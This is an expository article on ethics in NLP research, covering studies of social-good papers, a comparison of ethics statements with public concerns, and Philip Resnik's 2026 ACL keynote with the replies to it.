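Other researchers have counted how many NLP papers address social good. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2023) defined social good using the United Nations' development goals, such as health and education, and included work against online abuse and fake news. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* that, by this definition, the share of ACL papers about social good has approached 20% in recent years. A similar project, *NLP for Social Good* (2025), sorted 47,078 ACL papers into nine areas, including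 the harms of AI itself.

LeFevre and colleagues also found that papers by people who had published at least three times in ACL's venues were about three times as likely to address social good when they appeared outside the ACL archive. The figures fit two explanations. These researchers may care about social needs but expect doctors or teachers to be a better audience, or they may expect ACL's reviewers to prefer technical advances.

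They are also approximate. LeFevre and colleagues checked their software on 200 papers that ACL authors had published elsewhere. Human readers accepted 49 of the 69 papers it labelled as social good, and it missed another 25. Their definition of NLP is broad and includes papers that a database had labelled "machine learning". One of their two sample papers is about medical AI for radiology and skin disease.

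A socially useful topic does not guarantee a good result. A program that detects depression could count as health research even if an employer later used it to reject job applicants. Conversely, *Beyond Good Intentions* excludes general tasks such as machine translation, although a translation program may help a refugee talk to a doctor. These studies are better evidence of researchers' aims than of how they weigh harm against progress.

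### Where public concerns differ

Researchers can also weigh harms badly because they leave some out. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the concerns in 1,580 ethics statements with 200 people's answers to a survey. Of the 1,100 statements from 2023, 67% contained a disclaimer, such as an assurance that the work raised no ethical problems, 40% listed concerns, and 37% described steps the authors had taken to avoid problems. Many statements did more than one of these things.

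In their survey, Karamolegkou and colleagues first asked people to describe any ethical concerns about NLP in their own words. Respondents then rated their worry about common issues from 1 to 5 and could add further concerns at the end. The researchers divided respondents into regular users and a professional group that also included advanced users.

Professionals and regular users were about equally worried about bias, fairness and misinformation. Regular users were slightly more worried about misuse, privacy and toxic language, and professionals were more worried about the environment. Their open-ended answers differed more. Regular users mentioned unemployment, isolation, dependence on AI, the loss of creativity and critical thinking, and machines that people could no longer control. Many of these concerns did not appear in the ethics statements, whereas professionals mostly repeated concerns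 that did.

Part of the difference is in scope. An ethics statement covers one paper, and a researcher who improves a method for summarising news has little reason to predict mass unemployment. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked about NLP technology as a whole in their survey. The comparison between the two groups within the survey is fairer, but they recruited people through social media, online platforms and mailing lists, and most were between 20 and 40. An older or less connected group might have had different worries.

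The results still show a weakness in judging research one paper at a time. Thousands of papers together may help make millions of people dependent on chatbots, but no single paper does, so no author has to account for that harm. If Karamolegkou and colleagues are right about what worries the public, researchers could approve every project separately and still collectively cause the harm many people fear most.

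### Resnik's keynote and the replies

Resnik took up the direction of the whole field on 5 July 2026, in the opening keynote of ACL's annual conference. Resnik (2026), in *A New Balancing Act*, describes the talk as a call to action for NLP researchers. He argued that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", in which the commercial success of large language models had upset three balances. His own summary appears in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*:

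| What researchers now neglect | What has taken over |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from earlier generations of research | New approaches |
| Language as a distinctively human ability | Language as a way to put information into AI systems and get it out |
| Adding to human knowledge | Preparing young researchers for jobs, particularly in industry |

Resnik considers both columns legitimate and does not want researchers to give up language models, but he thinks the right-hand column has become overwhelmingly dominant. In the past, the field swung back when one approach went too far. He believes this no longer happens, because power is concentrated and the favoured methods need enormous resources.

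The keynote challenges the idea that society has to accept some harm in exchange for progress. Resnik thinks the imbalance is bad for science, because reviewers are overwhelmed by papers whose authors merely use a language model to "move a score". He also thinks it is bad for society, because companies have harmed people by deploying systems without a solid understanding of the theory behind them. If he is right, slower and deeper research would produce more knowledge and less harm.

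The argument that better understanding reduces harm is more convincing for error than for misuse. Someone who understands why a chatbot gives dangerous advice may be able to stop it. But WormGPT's customers could misuse it without understanding how language works, and research into how text persuades people could help fraudsters as well as defenders.

Before Resnik, Bender (2024) had used her presidential address to the society, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, to object to a shift of focus towards "AI", though she welcomed machine learning as a source of useful techniques. In another keynote in 2026, Yue Zhang also discussed the strain on reviewing. Zhang said that ACL had grown more than thirtyfold in two decades and blamed its problems, including poor reviews, largely on the growth of language-model research.

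Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for Language Log, replied to Resnik in July. He called the image of a swinging pendulum valid and useful but preferred one from a 2021 article he wrote with Kenneth Church, which compares research communities to herds that migrate with the seasons. Several communities always exist side by side, and some shrink almost to nothing before they grow again. The next dominant approach usually comes from a group that looks marginal at the time.

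This account is more hopeful, but it does not fully answer Resnik, who fears that small communities will no longer recover because students need jobs and the leading methods require computers that few universities can afford. Past recoveries are limited evidence against this, since earlier fashions depended less on a few rich companies.

Nissim wrote her paper before watching the keynote, then added a note welcoming how closely their ideas agreed. She proposes that the field consider splitting its work in two. Applied researchers would build heavily controlled models whose writing is recognisably artificial. Language researchers would build smaller models from natural text with little filtering, not intended for public use. She says she is not fully convinced by the idea.

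The split would ease the conflict between linguists who want an unadjusted model and companies that have to protect their customers. It would also make some misuse harder, since a chatbot that never sounds human is a poor tool for impersonating a manager. But the research models would attract criminals because nobody had restricted them, and WormGPT's creator used GPT-J despite EleutherAI's warnings. Nissim's language researchers would still have to decide who could download their models.
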